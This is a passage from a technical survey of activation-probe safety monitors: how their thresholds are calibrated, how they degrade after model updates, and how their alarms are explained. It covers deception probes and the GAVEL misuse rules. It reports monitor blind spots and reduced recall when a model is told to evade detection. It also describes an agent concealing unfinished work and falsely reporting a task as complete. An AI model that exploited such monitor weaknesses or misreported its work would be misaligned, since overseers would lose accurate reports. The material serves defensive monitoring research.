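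Both guarantees assume that the calibration cases come from the same distribution as live traffic, and neither improves a poor detector. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, which used scores from separate text models, false alarms on harmful-content data stayed within the limit. Recall came close to 100% on one dataset with a classifier trained for it, but stayed below 80% on another with the general-purpose Llama Guard.

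Returning no threshold is a useful result, because the developer learns before deployment that the limit cannot be supported. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a similar method for probes on models that control robots. For limits of 15% to 50%, the method returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the limit. The two methods it was compared with gave no such warning. None of the three had a mathematical guarantee on tasks outside the calibration data.

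### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao applied the threshold rule to four settings, each with its own definition of a case:

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | When it reads the activations | One case |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, with data from McKenzie and colleagues | Whether the stakes are high | On the user's input | One input |
| Refusals | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse | Before the reply | One underlying request |
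| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output | At the next model call after the agent receives the output | One security scenario with ten attempts |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | Before each browser action | One task template |

The results for the main activation monitor in each setting were:

| Setting | AUROC | Harmless calibration cases | False positives and recall, 5% limit | False positives and recall, 10% limit |
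|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.945 | 69 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
| Refusals | 0.934 | 372 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 0.803 | 100 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.874 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had set a target of 80% recall at both limits, and no monitor reached it. Adding features of the visible text raised recall on high-stakes requests to only 64.2% and 74.2%.

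The four monitors failed for different reasons. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 harmless calibration cases, too few to set a threshold even for a 10% limit, which needs 29. A monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm, so its false positive rate could have been misleadingly reported as zero. The refusal monitor had plenty of calibration cases and stayed within both limits, but too many refusals scored no higher than ordinary requests.

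On AgentDojo, the threshold set on the calibration cases should have kept false positives below 10% on the test cases, but the activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). A monitor that used only the visible text and one that combined text and activations each raised 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets contained different user tasks, which apparently shifted the scores.

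A second activation monitor on AgentDojo, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922. At the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction, and at the 10% limit it caught 4. Comparing the AUROC with these results is slightly unfair because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the recall and the threshold use the highest score from up to ten attempts. Gao leaves this monitor out of a chart of AUROC against recall for that reason. Catching none of 38 cases is also compatible with a true recall of up to about 9%.

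The number of attempts per case itself affects recall. When Gao recalculated the thresholds for a single attempt per case, the text monitor's recall at the 5% limit was 36%, compared with 19% for three attempts and 5% for ten. The exact decline is uncertain because the number of cases differed between versions, and the single-attempt version had only 14 positive cases. But a developer cannot take a threshold from a test with ten attempts and use it on an agent that tries once.

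The refusal data also show that AUROC can be the wrong target for training. Gao retrained the monitor to optimise its ranking only at false positive rates up to 10%. Overall AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The test was exploratory and used data whose results were already known, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

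Gao acknowledges several limits in the study. AgentDojo had only 38 of the 40 positive cases that the plan required, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 of the 29 required harmless test cases. Both tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered only one type of attack. The analyses of high-stakes requests and refusals were retrospective. The ten-attempt cases are a stress test, and in AgentDojo a scenario with both safe and unsafe attempts counts towards both error rates. Gao did not measure the cost of reviewing alarms or test attackers who adapt to the monitor. The four settings are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often probes fail as alarms in general.

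### When a stated probability can be trusted

A probe's scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it scores 0.8 are harmful. A probe can rank cases perfectly without being calibrated. If it gives every harmful case 0.9 and every harmless case 0.8, its AUROC is perfect, but its probabilities are badly wrong for the harmless cases.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups cases into bins by stated probability and averages the absolute gap between each bin's mean stated probability and its observed frequency of positives, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. For example, if half of the cases have a mean stated probability of 0.9 but only 70% are positive, and the other half have a mean of 0.2 but 30% are positive, the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. Researchers often treat a value below 0.05 as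 good.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured the calibration error of probes that judge whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on questions in four writing styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. The mean error was 0.341. Platt scaling, which fits a new logistic function to the raw scores, reduced it to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because there was too little calibration data for such a flexible method. After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style still had an error above 0.05.

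The probes of McKenzie and colleagues mostly gave probabilities that were too low compared with GPT-4o's labels. The size of the error varied between datasets, so a single correction for all traffic would not have fixed it.

A calibrated probe, like the fitted weighted sum, needs adjusting when harm is rarer in live traffic than in the test data. Suppose half the test conversations are harmful but only one in 10,000 live conversations is. A live conversation that scores 0.9 then has about a 0.09% chance of being harmful, and one that scores 0.999 has about a 9% chance.

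If the scores are calibrated probabilities, a developer can calculate the alarm threshold from how bad each kind of error is. For example, if missing a harmful conversation is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary review, raising an alarm is worthwhile whenever the probability that a conversation is harmful exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. This calculation gives the wrong threshold if the scores are miscalibrated.

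### What an auditor should see beside a score

An auditor who sees only "deception: 0.97" will tend to read it as a probability of 97%. A more useful display would include:

- **How rare the score is.** For example, one harmless case in 200 scores at least this high, where a case means the same thing as it does in the auditor's queue.
- **How often similar alarms were right.** If reviewers confirmed 12 of the last 400 alarms in this score range, the auditor should see both numbers as well as the 3%. With 400 alarms, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 5%.
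- **How many chances there were.** The highest of 200 readings is weaker evidence than the same score from a single reading, unless the threshold already allows for this.
- **Where the threshold came from.** The auditor needs to know which model version and what kinds of conversation the calibration covered, and whether the present case resembles them.

A report of false alarms should also give rates for separate groups, because an overall rate can hide large differences. At the 5% limit on AgentDojo, the text monitor had an overall false positive rate of 2.7%, but both false alarms came from tasks in the workplace chat application Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Two alarms are too few to establish a rate for Slack, and Gao does not claim one, but they show why an auditor responsible for Slack should not rely on the overall rate.

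Developers can estimate precision from reviewed alarms, but not recall, because nobody reviews the conversations that the monitor missed. Randomly checking unflagged traffic is inefficient when harm is rare. In the example at the start of this section, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain on average 0.4 of the 40 missed harmful ones. Developers therefore have to estimate recall with constructed test cases, which may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

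### After the model or the data change

A threshold can fail while the probe still ranks cases reasonably well. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on textbook prose and tested them on the other writing styles. The AUROC fell by only about 0.10 on average, but for one model the best cutoff (the one that maximises recall minus false positive rate) ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A threshold that suits doctors' notes could therefore be useless for patients' questions about the same illness.

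Updates to the model cause a similar problem, because the activations change while the probe's weights stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and tested them, unchanged, after 12 kinds of update. After quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the tests. It fell by that much in 43% of the tests after LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of additional weights, and in 54% after LoRA on a quantised model.

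The probes differed widely in how well they survived:

| Probe | Tests with an AUROC drop of 0.05 or more | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High stakes | 21.0% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe requests versus safe lookalikes | 7.9% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

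The high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 in AUROC but nearly 12 percentage points of recall, so a developer who checked only the AUROC after an update would have missed most of the damage. The recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless examples, so a 1% false positive rate amounts to one or two false alarms. By Gao's rule, certifying that rate would take 299 harmless examples.

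Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same texts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones. The original probe then scores the mapped activations. Of 216 tests, 111 needed repair, and the map was enough in all 111. For harmful requests and personal information, the AUROC returned almost exactly to its original level. The updated model evidently still represented the information, but along a different direction.

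A test counted as repaired if the probe regained at least half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, which is lenient for a safety monitor. Duan reports that no test required recalibrated scores, but rescaling scores cannot change AUROC, so this result does not show whether the old threshold still works. A probe could meet the repair criterion and still flag twice as many harmless conversations as before at the old threshold.

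The developer should therefore set the threshold again after every fine-tuning, even if the probe has been repaired. This is the easier part, because the threshold rule uses only harmless cases and ordinary traffic is almost entirely harmless. A few harmful conversations in the sample would tend to raise the threshold, which lowers recall but does not add false alarms. To measure how much the updated monitor still catches, the developer has to run labelled harmful cases through the new model.

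## Scores built from named indicators and written rules

Even when an alarm is well calibrated, an auditor still has to work out which behaviour the score refers to. A developer can make this easier by building the score from named parts, either as a weighted sum of probe scores or with a written rule such as "makes a threat and mentions taxes". In both designs, the auditor can follow every step from the named parts to the alarm, but it is much harder to follow how the parts were detected.

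### Contributions in a weighted sum

In the earlier example of a fitted weighted sum, the log-odds of harm start at −3 and the three probes raise them to 0.3:

| Part | z | Weight | Contribution | Log-odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Deception | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Reward hacking | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| High stakes | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up exactly to the score, and none depends on the other probes' results. A contribution of 2.4 in log-odds from the deception score means that it multiplied the odds of harm by e^2.4, or about 11.

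How much an indicator adds to a probability depends on the order in which the indicators are counted. The deception score raises the probability of harm from 5% to 35% if it is counted first, and from 11% to 57% if it is counted last. A display that credits deception with "47 percentage points" is therefore showing a figure that depends partly on the order of the calculation.

Each contribution also depends on the baseline. A z-score of 0 is the average for harmless conversations, so deception's contribution of 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 compares this conversation with a typical harmless one. An auditor who sees only alarms may want to compare it with other alarms instead. If their average deception score is z = 3, the contribution becomes 1.2 × (2 − 3) = −1.2, so deception lowers this conversation's score relative to the average alarm.

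Overlapping probes cause a worse problem. Take a battery with two deception probes that always give the same z-score, here 2.0. Any two weights that add up to 1.2 produce the same combined score for every conversation:

| Weight, probe 1 | Weight, probe 2 | Contribution, probe 1 | Contribution, probe 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 2.2 | −1.0 | 4.4 | −2.0 | 2.4 |

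All three versions raise the same alarms, so testing the alarms cannot show which explanation is right. In the last row, one probe looks like very strong evidence of deception and the other like evidence against it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights would choose the equal split, but only because 0.6² + 0.6² is the smallest possible sum of squares, which has nothing to do with the conversation.

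Real probes are rarely exact copies, so the training data do favour some split of the credit between them. But at a correlation of 0.85, a slightly different training set could move much of the credit from one probe to another. The group's total is more stable, so a sensible display would add up the contributions of heavily overlapping probes and give the group one name. Grouping the six deception probes that Natarajan and colleagues found to be so similar would lose the distinction between, say, evasion and white lies, but the scores gave little support for that distinction.

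### Dividing a maximum

Under the maximum rule, the same conversation scores 2.0 because that is its deception score. The simplest explanation gives the deception probe all the credit. Another method credits each probe with the amount the score would fall without it. The score would fall to 1.0 without the deception probe and would not change without either of the others, so the credits add up to only half the score. If a duplicate deception probe also scored 2.0, removing either copy would change nothing, and no probe would get any credit.

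In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way around this for joint ventures, where the proceeds have to be divided among the members. Applied to a battery, his method adds the probes one at a time, measures how much each one raises the score, and averages each probe's increases over all possible orders. The score starts at 0, the average for harmless conversations.

| Order of arrival | Deception (2.0) | Reward hacking (0.5) | High stakes (1.0) |
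|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, reward hacking, high stakes | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deception, high stakes, reward hacking | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward hacking, deception, high stakes | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward hacking, high stakes, deception | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High stakes, deception, reward hacking | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| High stakes, reward hacking, deception | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 1.42 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

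Before rounding, the averages add up to exactly 2.0. Ten probes can arrive in 3.6 million orders, but when the score is a maximum, a shortcut avoids going through them all. All three probes reach 0.5, so they share that part equally and get 0.167 each. Only the deception and high-stakes probes reach 1.0, so each gets half of the next 0.5. Only the deception probe goes higher, so it gets all of the last 1.0. For a weighted sum, the method adds no new information, because a probe adds the same amount in whatever order it arrives.

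Shapley values always account for the whole score, but I would hesitate to show them to an auditor who wants to know what caused an alarm.

 

This division credits the high-stakes probe with 0.42, although the alarm would have been identical if that probe had scored 0. The division also depends on which other probes the developer installed. Adding a duplicate deception probe raises the total credit for deception from 1.42 to 1.58 and lowers the other probes' credit, even though the conversation is the same. When the overall score is the maximum of the probe scores, it is probably more useful to report the name of the highest-scoring probe and the runner-up's score.

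### Contributions that add up over a conversation

A score can also be a sum over time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, monitor agents with a single direction u. They measure how far each new piece of context, such as a user's message or a tool's output, moves the activation along it:

rᵢ = (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ)·u

Aₜ = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ = (hₜ₊₁ − h₀)·u

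Here hᵢ is the activation at the last token before piece i arrives, and h₀ is the activation after the system prompt. The intermediate terms cancel, so the contributions add up exactly to the total movement from h₀. When A passes the threshold, the system treats the piece with the largest r as the trigger and adds a reminder about it to the agent's context.

Contributions that add up exactly to the score can still point to the wrong piece, so an exact sum is no evidence that an explanation is right. With an ordinary difference-of-means direction, the contributions added up exactly, but harmless messages and tool outputs also moved the activation a little, and these movements accumulated over a long task. On ASEval, a benchmark that plants harmful instructions in otherwise harmless tasks, the running score peaked at the opening piece in 17% to 100% of harmful runs, depending on the model.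 Wang and colleagues then removed from u the average harmless movement and the main directions in which harmless movements vary. Across six models, the AUROC rose from 0.57–0.71 to 0.90–0.98.

Naming one piece also makes less sense when the harm is spread across several pieces. In the other benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, attackers split a harmful task into steps that are each permissible but all advance the attack, so the largest contribution may be only slightly larger than the rest.

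### Eighteen indicators of misaligned thinking

A label such as "deception" still covers many different things. In *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) define 18 narrower indicators and detect each with a linear probe. Each indicator is a thought process that can form part of misbehaviour such as strategic deception, self-preservation or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). An automated pipeline guided by "meta-plans" generates multi-turn conversations to train the probes.

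The test data differed in kind from the training data, combining established benchmarks, misbehaviour that an automated system had elicited, and natural harmless conversations. Across five kinds of misbehaviour, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935, about the same as a strong language-model judge, and had a low false positive rate on harmless traffic. This is encouraging because probes often lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar data. But the probes and the judge may still differ widely at a strict threshold, as the two monitors in BashArena did.

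Eighteen indicator scores also have to become one verdict. *AgentDecept*, which adapts this method and shares an author with the original study, uses a simple rule. Zhang and colleagues raise an alarm if any of their three probes crosses its threshold. The name of that probe then gives the auditor something specific to check:

- **Falsification:** find the claim and compare it with the record of what the agent did.
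- **Equivocation:** find a problem that the agent had already seen, and check whether the report plays it down.
- **Concealment:** find a fact that the agent knew and left out of a report that should have included it.

Concealment takes the most work to confirm. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add songs to a Spotify playlist and remove others. It made the additions but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task as complete and reported only the additions. Every statement in such a report can be true, so an auditor has to compare the report with the original request to see what is missing.

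At a false positive rate of 5%, the three named probes together caught eight fewer deceptive runs than the falsification probe did alone, probably because false alarms add up across probes, so each probe needs a stricter threshold. A battery of 18 probes would need even stricter thresholds.

A list of indicators can also include behaviour that rarely occurs in the available data. Across the nine models in *AgentDecept*, the language-model judge classified 414 deceptive runs by type, with 343 labelled falsification, 69 concealment and only 2 equivocation. To make up for the shortage, Zhang and colleagues wrote 12 scenario templates and had Gemini 3.8 Flash generate matching deceptive and honest dialogues from them. These dialogues provide enough text to train an equivocation probe, but two real cases are far too few to test it.

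### Written rules over named elements

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) uses written logical rules instead of a weighted sum. It detects 23 "cognitive elements" in a model's activations and raises an alarm when these elements satisfy a rule.

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Directives to the user | Buy; click or enter; download or install; go somewhere; grant or approve; provide or give; send or transfer |
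| Tasks | Create content; build trust; craft an SQL query |
| Behaviours | Engage emotionally; threaten; spread hate speech; masquerade as human; be sycophantic; be conspiratorial |
| Topics | Taxation; incorrect SQL syntax; electoral politics; personal information; payment tools; LGBTQ+; ethnoracial identity |

To collect training data, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write short examples of each element, such as threatening sentences. They gave the monitored model each example with the instruction "Think about [element] while revising the following", and recorded its activations as it wrote the revision. This gave better detection than feeding in the examples alone, presumably because the model had to use the concept rather than just read it.

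In the middle and later layers, Rozenfeld and colleagues record the output of attention, the calculation through which each token takes in information from earlier ones. On Mistral-7B, these outputs gave an average recall of 95.5%, compared with 82.3% for activations from the other main part of each layer. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* found almost no difference between such locations, but it measured AUROC, not recall.

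The classifier is a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from one token to the next. It processes five tokens at a time and gives a separate probability for each of the 23 elements, so it can detect several at once. The researchers trained it on 300 examples per element, each labelled with a single element, yet in 54% of the test dialogues it detected more than one element on some tokens.

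The system also keeps a list of 23 ones and zeros. An entry changes to 1 when the classifier detects that element, and in most of the experiments it stays at 1 for the rest of the conversation. After each update, the system checks the rules against the list. The phishing rule is:

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

Here is how the rule would work when a user asks for help with messages in a bank's name (an invented example):

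| What the model writes | Newly detected | On the list | Phishing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation of how banks word security notices | Nothing | Nothing | False |
| A notice to customers that their account is locked | Create content | Create content | False |
| A line telling customers to click a link to unlock it | Click or enter | Create content, click or enter | True |

The auditor sees which rule raised the alarm and the words where the classifier detected each element. The auditor can just as easily see that the rule would raise a false alarm on a school fair invitation with a registration link, which contains the same two elements.

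Anyone can check such a rule, and checking can reveal mistakes. Rozenfeld and colleagues print the phishing rule both as a formula and in a version for human readers. The readable version lists a directive to "grant" where the formula has "provide or give". GAVEL treats these as separate elements: "grant" covers giving someone access, and "provide or give" covers handing over information. The mismatch is probably an error in the paper, not the software, but an auditor who relied on the readable version would misunderstand what the rule covers.

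### What rules can express

Some rules cannot be rewritten as a weighted sum with a threshold. The rule for romance scams requires emotional engagement, plus a directive or a mention of payment tools, plus an attempt to build trust or to pass as human. Consider four conversations that all contain emotional engagement:

| Other elements present | Romance rule |
|---|---|
| Send or transfer, build trust | True |
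| Payment tools, masquerade as human | True |
| Send or transfer, payment tools | False |
| Build trust, masquerade as human | False |

Together, the two conversations that satisfy the rule contain each of the four elements once, and so do the two that do not. The two pairs therefore have the same total score whatever the weights, so no threshold can have both scores from one pair above it and both from the other below it.

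A yes-or-no rule gives the operator no way to adjust its sensitivity, so Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a continuous score. For a rule that requires k elements, it is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

S = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

If "create content" has a probability of 0.9 and "click or enter" 0.4, the score is 0.6. If the second probability is only 0.01, the score drops to 0.09, whereas an ordinary average would still be about 0.46. So one missing element keeps the score low, as in the original rule. The logarithm of S is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities, so an auditor can again split it into contributions and see which element lowered the score.

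### Results on nine kinds of misuse

The researchers tested GAVEL on phishing, SQL injection (an attack on databases), content that reinforces delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, election propaganda, racism and three kinds of scam. For each category, they used 100 misuse conversations and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. The table gives averages for GAVEL and some of the eight alternatives. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations that raise no alarm.

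| Method | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Activation classifier trained on the nine kinds of misuse | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 4 (text) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's moderation service (text) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| CAST (projection onto a learned direction) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds per token to a generation time of 31.8 milliseconds, a delay of less than 1%.

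The activation classifier is the most informative comparison because it also reads activations but has no named elements. Most of its false alarms came from phishing, where it flagged 35% of the harmless conversations. However, it was trained on 9,000 malicious dialogues and no harmless ones, so it had little chance to learn the difference. GAVEL had no harmless training data either, but most of the probes described earlier were trained with harmless examples. Comparing GAVEL with one of those probes would have been a harder test of whether named elements improve precision.

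The test conversations may also have been easy for GAVEL. GPT-4.1 wrote both the examples of each element and the test dialogues, so the two may be worded similarly. The near-zero false positive rates also don't hold in all of the paper's experiments. For online shopping scams, the rate is 0% in the main comparison, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in the test of where to record activations.

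GAVEL did less well on ordinary conversations. It flagged 8.8% of UltraChat, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant, and 0.8% of DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. The plain activation classifier flagged fewer, at 3% and 0%. If only 100 in a million conversations were harmful, as in the earlier example, then at a rate of 8.8% only about one in 900 flagged conversations would be harmful.

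This may be because four of the nine rules require "create content", and people often ask an assistant to write things. The elections rule is only "create content AND electoral politics", so a school essay about voting systems would also satisfy it. A CV could satisfy the phishing rule, since it is new content that includes personal information.

The list of detected elements probably adds to the problem because nothing removes an entry. Suppose each exchange in a harmless conversation has a 5% chance of containing one element and an independent 5% chance of containing another. Over 12 exchanges, the chance that both elements appear in the same exchange at least once is 3%, but the chance that both appear somewhere in the conversation is 21%. Removing older entries would reduce such alarms, but it could miss a romance scam in which the scammer builds trust long before asking for money.

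The long memory helps against attackers who hide misuse in irrelevant text, since harmless text cannot remove an element from the list. When Rozenfeld and colleagues mixed misuse with large amounts of harmless text, GAVEL still caught 86% to 100%, depending on the kind of misuse, while GPT-4 as a text monitor caught between 0% and 55%. When they told the model to avoid detection, GAVEL's recall for tax scams fell to 71%, while GPT-4 caught 91%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results do not show how a current text monitor would perform.

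GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL on the plain test conversations. Giving it the definitions behind GAVEL's rules raised its average recall from 92% to 94%, but also raised its average false positive rate from 0.1% to almost 6%. Most of the increase in false positives came from elections, where it flagged 30% of the harmless conversations. This may be another sign that the elections rule is too broad.

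GAVEL is still a research project, according to *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, SC Media's report on the GAVEL presentation at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference.

### What the rule leaves unexplained

Rozenfeld and colleagues describe GAVEL as inherently interpretable because an auditor can see both the rule and the tokens that triggered it. This description is accurate for the step from elements to alarm. The rules can also be used to explain why there was no alarm. Every baseline flagged a harmless tutorial on database queries, but GAVEL did not, because its rule for SQL injection requires both a query and incorrect syntax, and the tutorial's queries were correct.

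The step from activations to elements remains opaque. For each token, the recurrent network receives tens of thousands of numbers and combines them nonlinearly with what it carried over from earlier tokens. If it outputs "build trust" at a certain word, the auditor cannot see why it did so there. A linear probe for each element would have given a score that splits exactly into contributions from the activation's entries, although those entries have no names. Explaining scores at the level of activations and testing whether an element's name is accurate are separate problems.

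A readable rule can mislead if one of its elements is misnamed. If the "build trust" detector actually responded to scams in general, the romance rule would still catch romance scams and look like a precise definition, but the explanation shown to the auditor would be wrong.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports a related failure, which it calls rule blindness, in systems that receive their rules as text. Deleting the rule that supposedly governed a case, or replacing it with an unrelated one, left detection accuracy unchanged for every guard model in the audit. GAVEL cannot fail in this way, because software evaluates its rules and deleting a rule removes the alarms it would trigger. But this only guarantees that the software applies the rule to the elements the classifier detected, even if those detections are wrong.

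### Cases that nobody listed

Written rules can miss cases their authors did not think of. GAVEL's rule for tax scams requires both a threat and the topic of taxation. A scammer who promises a refund in return for bank details makes no threat, so the rule would not apply. The SQL rule covers malformed or illogical queries, but some injection attacks use valid ones.

*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026), which presents another rule-based system, GUARDEN, acknowledges that the system's coverage depends on how complete the safety rule is. It adds that safety in practice also requires expert judgment and reasoning by analogy from earlier cases, neither of which GUARDEN provides.

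Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that having to state exactly what counts as a violation is a strength, because high-stakes uses need definitions that people can inspect and audit. They point to computer security, where defenders have long shared detection rules for tools such as Snort and YARA, and expect a similar community to extend GAVEL's list. They present GAVEL as a supplement to other safeguards.

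The rule would miss the refund scam, but anyone who reads the rule can find the gap before a scammer does. A probe trained on examples of tax scams might or might not catch the refund version, and nobody could tell which from its weights. The comparison with computer security is less convincing, because a Snort rule can match exact features of network traffic, whereas a GAVEL rule depends on a classifier to detect that a passage "builds trust".

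To reduce the work of writing rules, the researchers built a tool that uses language models to propose new elements and rules and to generate the training examples. On samples from three public datasets, its rules caught 76% to 98% of misuse, depending on the category. These results measure only recall, not how many harmless conversations the rules would flag. Someone also has to read the new rules, because the main argument for using rules is that people can check them.

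A general misuse probe could run beside the rules to catch some of what they miss. If it gives a high score and no rule applies, the auditor gets no named reason, but a rule may be missing. Adding that rule is quick only if the list already contains the right elements, because each new element requires new examples, new activations and retraining the classifier. To detect covert advertising in medical advice, Rozenfeld and colleagues needed elements for healthcare, deception, promotion and role playing, none of which is among the original 23. With these elements added, GAVEL caught 73% of the cases at a false positive rate of 1%, while GPT-4 caught 24% with no false positives.

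## Tracing a score back to words, features and verbal descriptions

Named probes and written rules don't explain why a particular activation scored high on "deception" or "build trust". Researchers have tried to explain this by dividing the score among the words of the text or among named features of the activation, and by training a language model to describe the activation in prose.

### Which words produced the score

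Under mean pooling, each token contributes exactly sₜ/T to a linear probe's score, where sₜ is the token's own score and T is the number of tokens. Highlighting words by their contributions therefore takes almost no extra computation. However, each activation also depends on earlier tokens, so a word's high score may be caused by the words before it.

Suppose a prompt reads "The brakes are worn" and the model replies "The brakes are fine". With one token per word, a deception probe might give these scores (all numbers invented):

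| | The | brakes | are | worn / fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Reply | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

The scores add up to 9.6, and their mean is 1.2. Highlighting would mark "fine", which supplies 71% of the total, and almost ignore "worn", which supplies 4%. If we replace "worn" with "new", keep the same reply and run the model again, the reply becomes true and the mean might fall to 0.2. The total would then drop by 8.0, but only 0.4 of that could come from the replaced word's own score. The other 7.6 would come from the reply, whose activations had carried the information about the worn brakes.

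Replacing "fine" with "bad" might lower the mean by 0.85. The effects of the two replacements then add up to 1.85, more than the whole score, because the lie depends on both words. If the prompt had mentioned the worn brakes twice, replacing either mention alone might have changed nothing. The effects of replacing words therefore can't be treated as shares of a score. An auditor can use highlighting to help find the suspicious statement, then replace words to help establish what made it suspicious.

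The result also depends on what replaces the word. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, which may shift the activations for reasons unrelated to the probe's target. Replacing "worn" with "old" would test something different from replacing it with "new".

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but that obvious cue turned out not to matter. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and signs of Russian had appeared in its activations before that word. Because the model wrote a new reply in this test, the researchers were examining the cause of its behaviour, not the cause of a probe's score. To explain a score, the auditor should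 normally keep the reply fixed.

Testing each word of a 1,000-word prompt separately takes 1,000 more runs of the model. If a single passage is responsible for the score, replacing half of the remaining text at a time finds it in about ten runs. That is practical for an alarm under review, but not for all traffic.

Other pooling rules complicate the sum. Attention-weighted contributions still add up exactly, but the weights must total 1, so changing one word also changes the weights of the others. With a rolling window, only the tokens in the highest-scoring window contribute to the score, and replacing one of them may move the maximum to another passage.

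### Dividing the score among features

Even after finding the right token, the auditor still needs to know what its activation represents. The learned directions of a sparse autoencoder, called features, can help because people can name them:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, and e is whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Multiplying by the probe's weights divides the score in the same way:

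w·h = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e

People or language models name a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. Leaving out constant terms, a deception probe's score might divide like this:

| Part | Activity f | w·d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature "claims that work is finished" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature "quotes an error message" | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Error | | | 0.4 |
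| Total | | | 1.7 |

The division is exact, but 0.4 of the 1.7, or 24%, has no description. If a display listed only the named features, their contributions would total 1.3, and the auditor could assume that this was the whole score.

Percentages can mislead when large contributions cancel. Contributions of 5.0, −3.7 and an error of 0.4 also add up to 1.7. The error is again 24% of the score, but a small mistake in either feature would matter more. Showing the contributions themselves is safer, as it is for whole probes.

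An autoencoder that reproduces activations well can still miss most of what a probe measures. If it captures 90% of the variance, the error is typically about 32% as long as the activation (the square root of 0.1, with lengths measured from the average activation). If the activation has a cosine of only 0.1 with the probe direction, an error lying along that direction could contribute about three times the whole score. The autoencoder's overall accuracy doesn't determine w·e, so the developer has to measure it for each probe.

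### Probes trained on features

A developer can avoid the unexplained remainder by training a linear probe on the feature activities instead of the raw activation. The probe's score then consists entirely of feature contributions, but the probe may detect less because it lacks the information in e.

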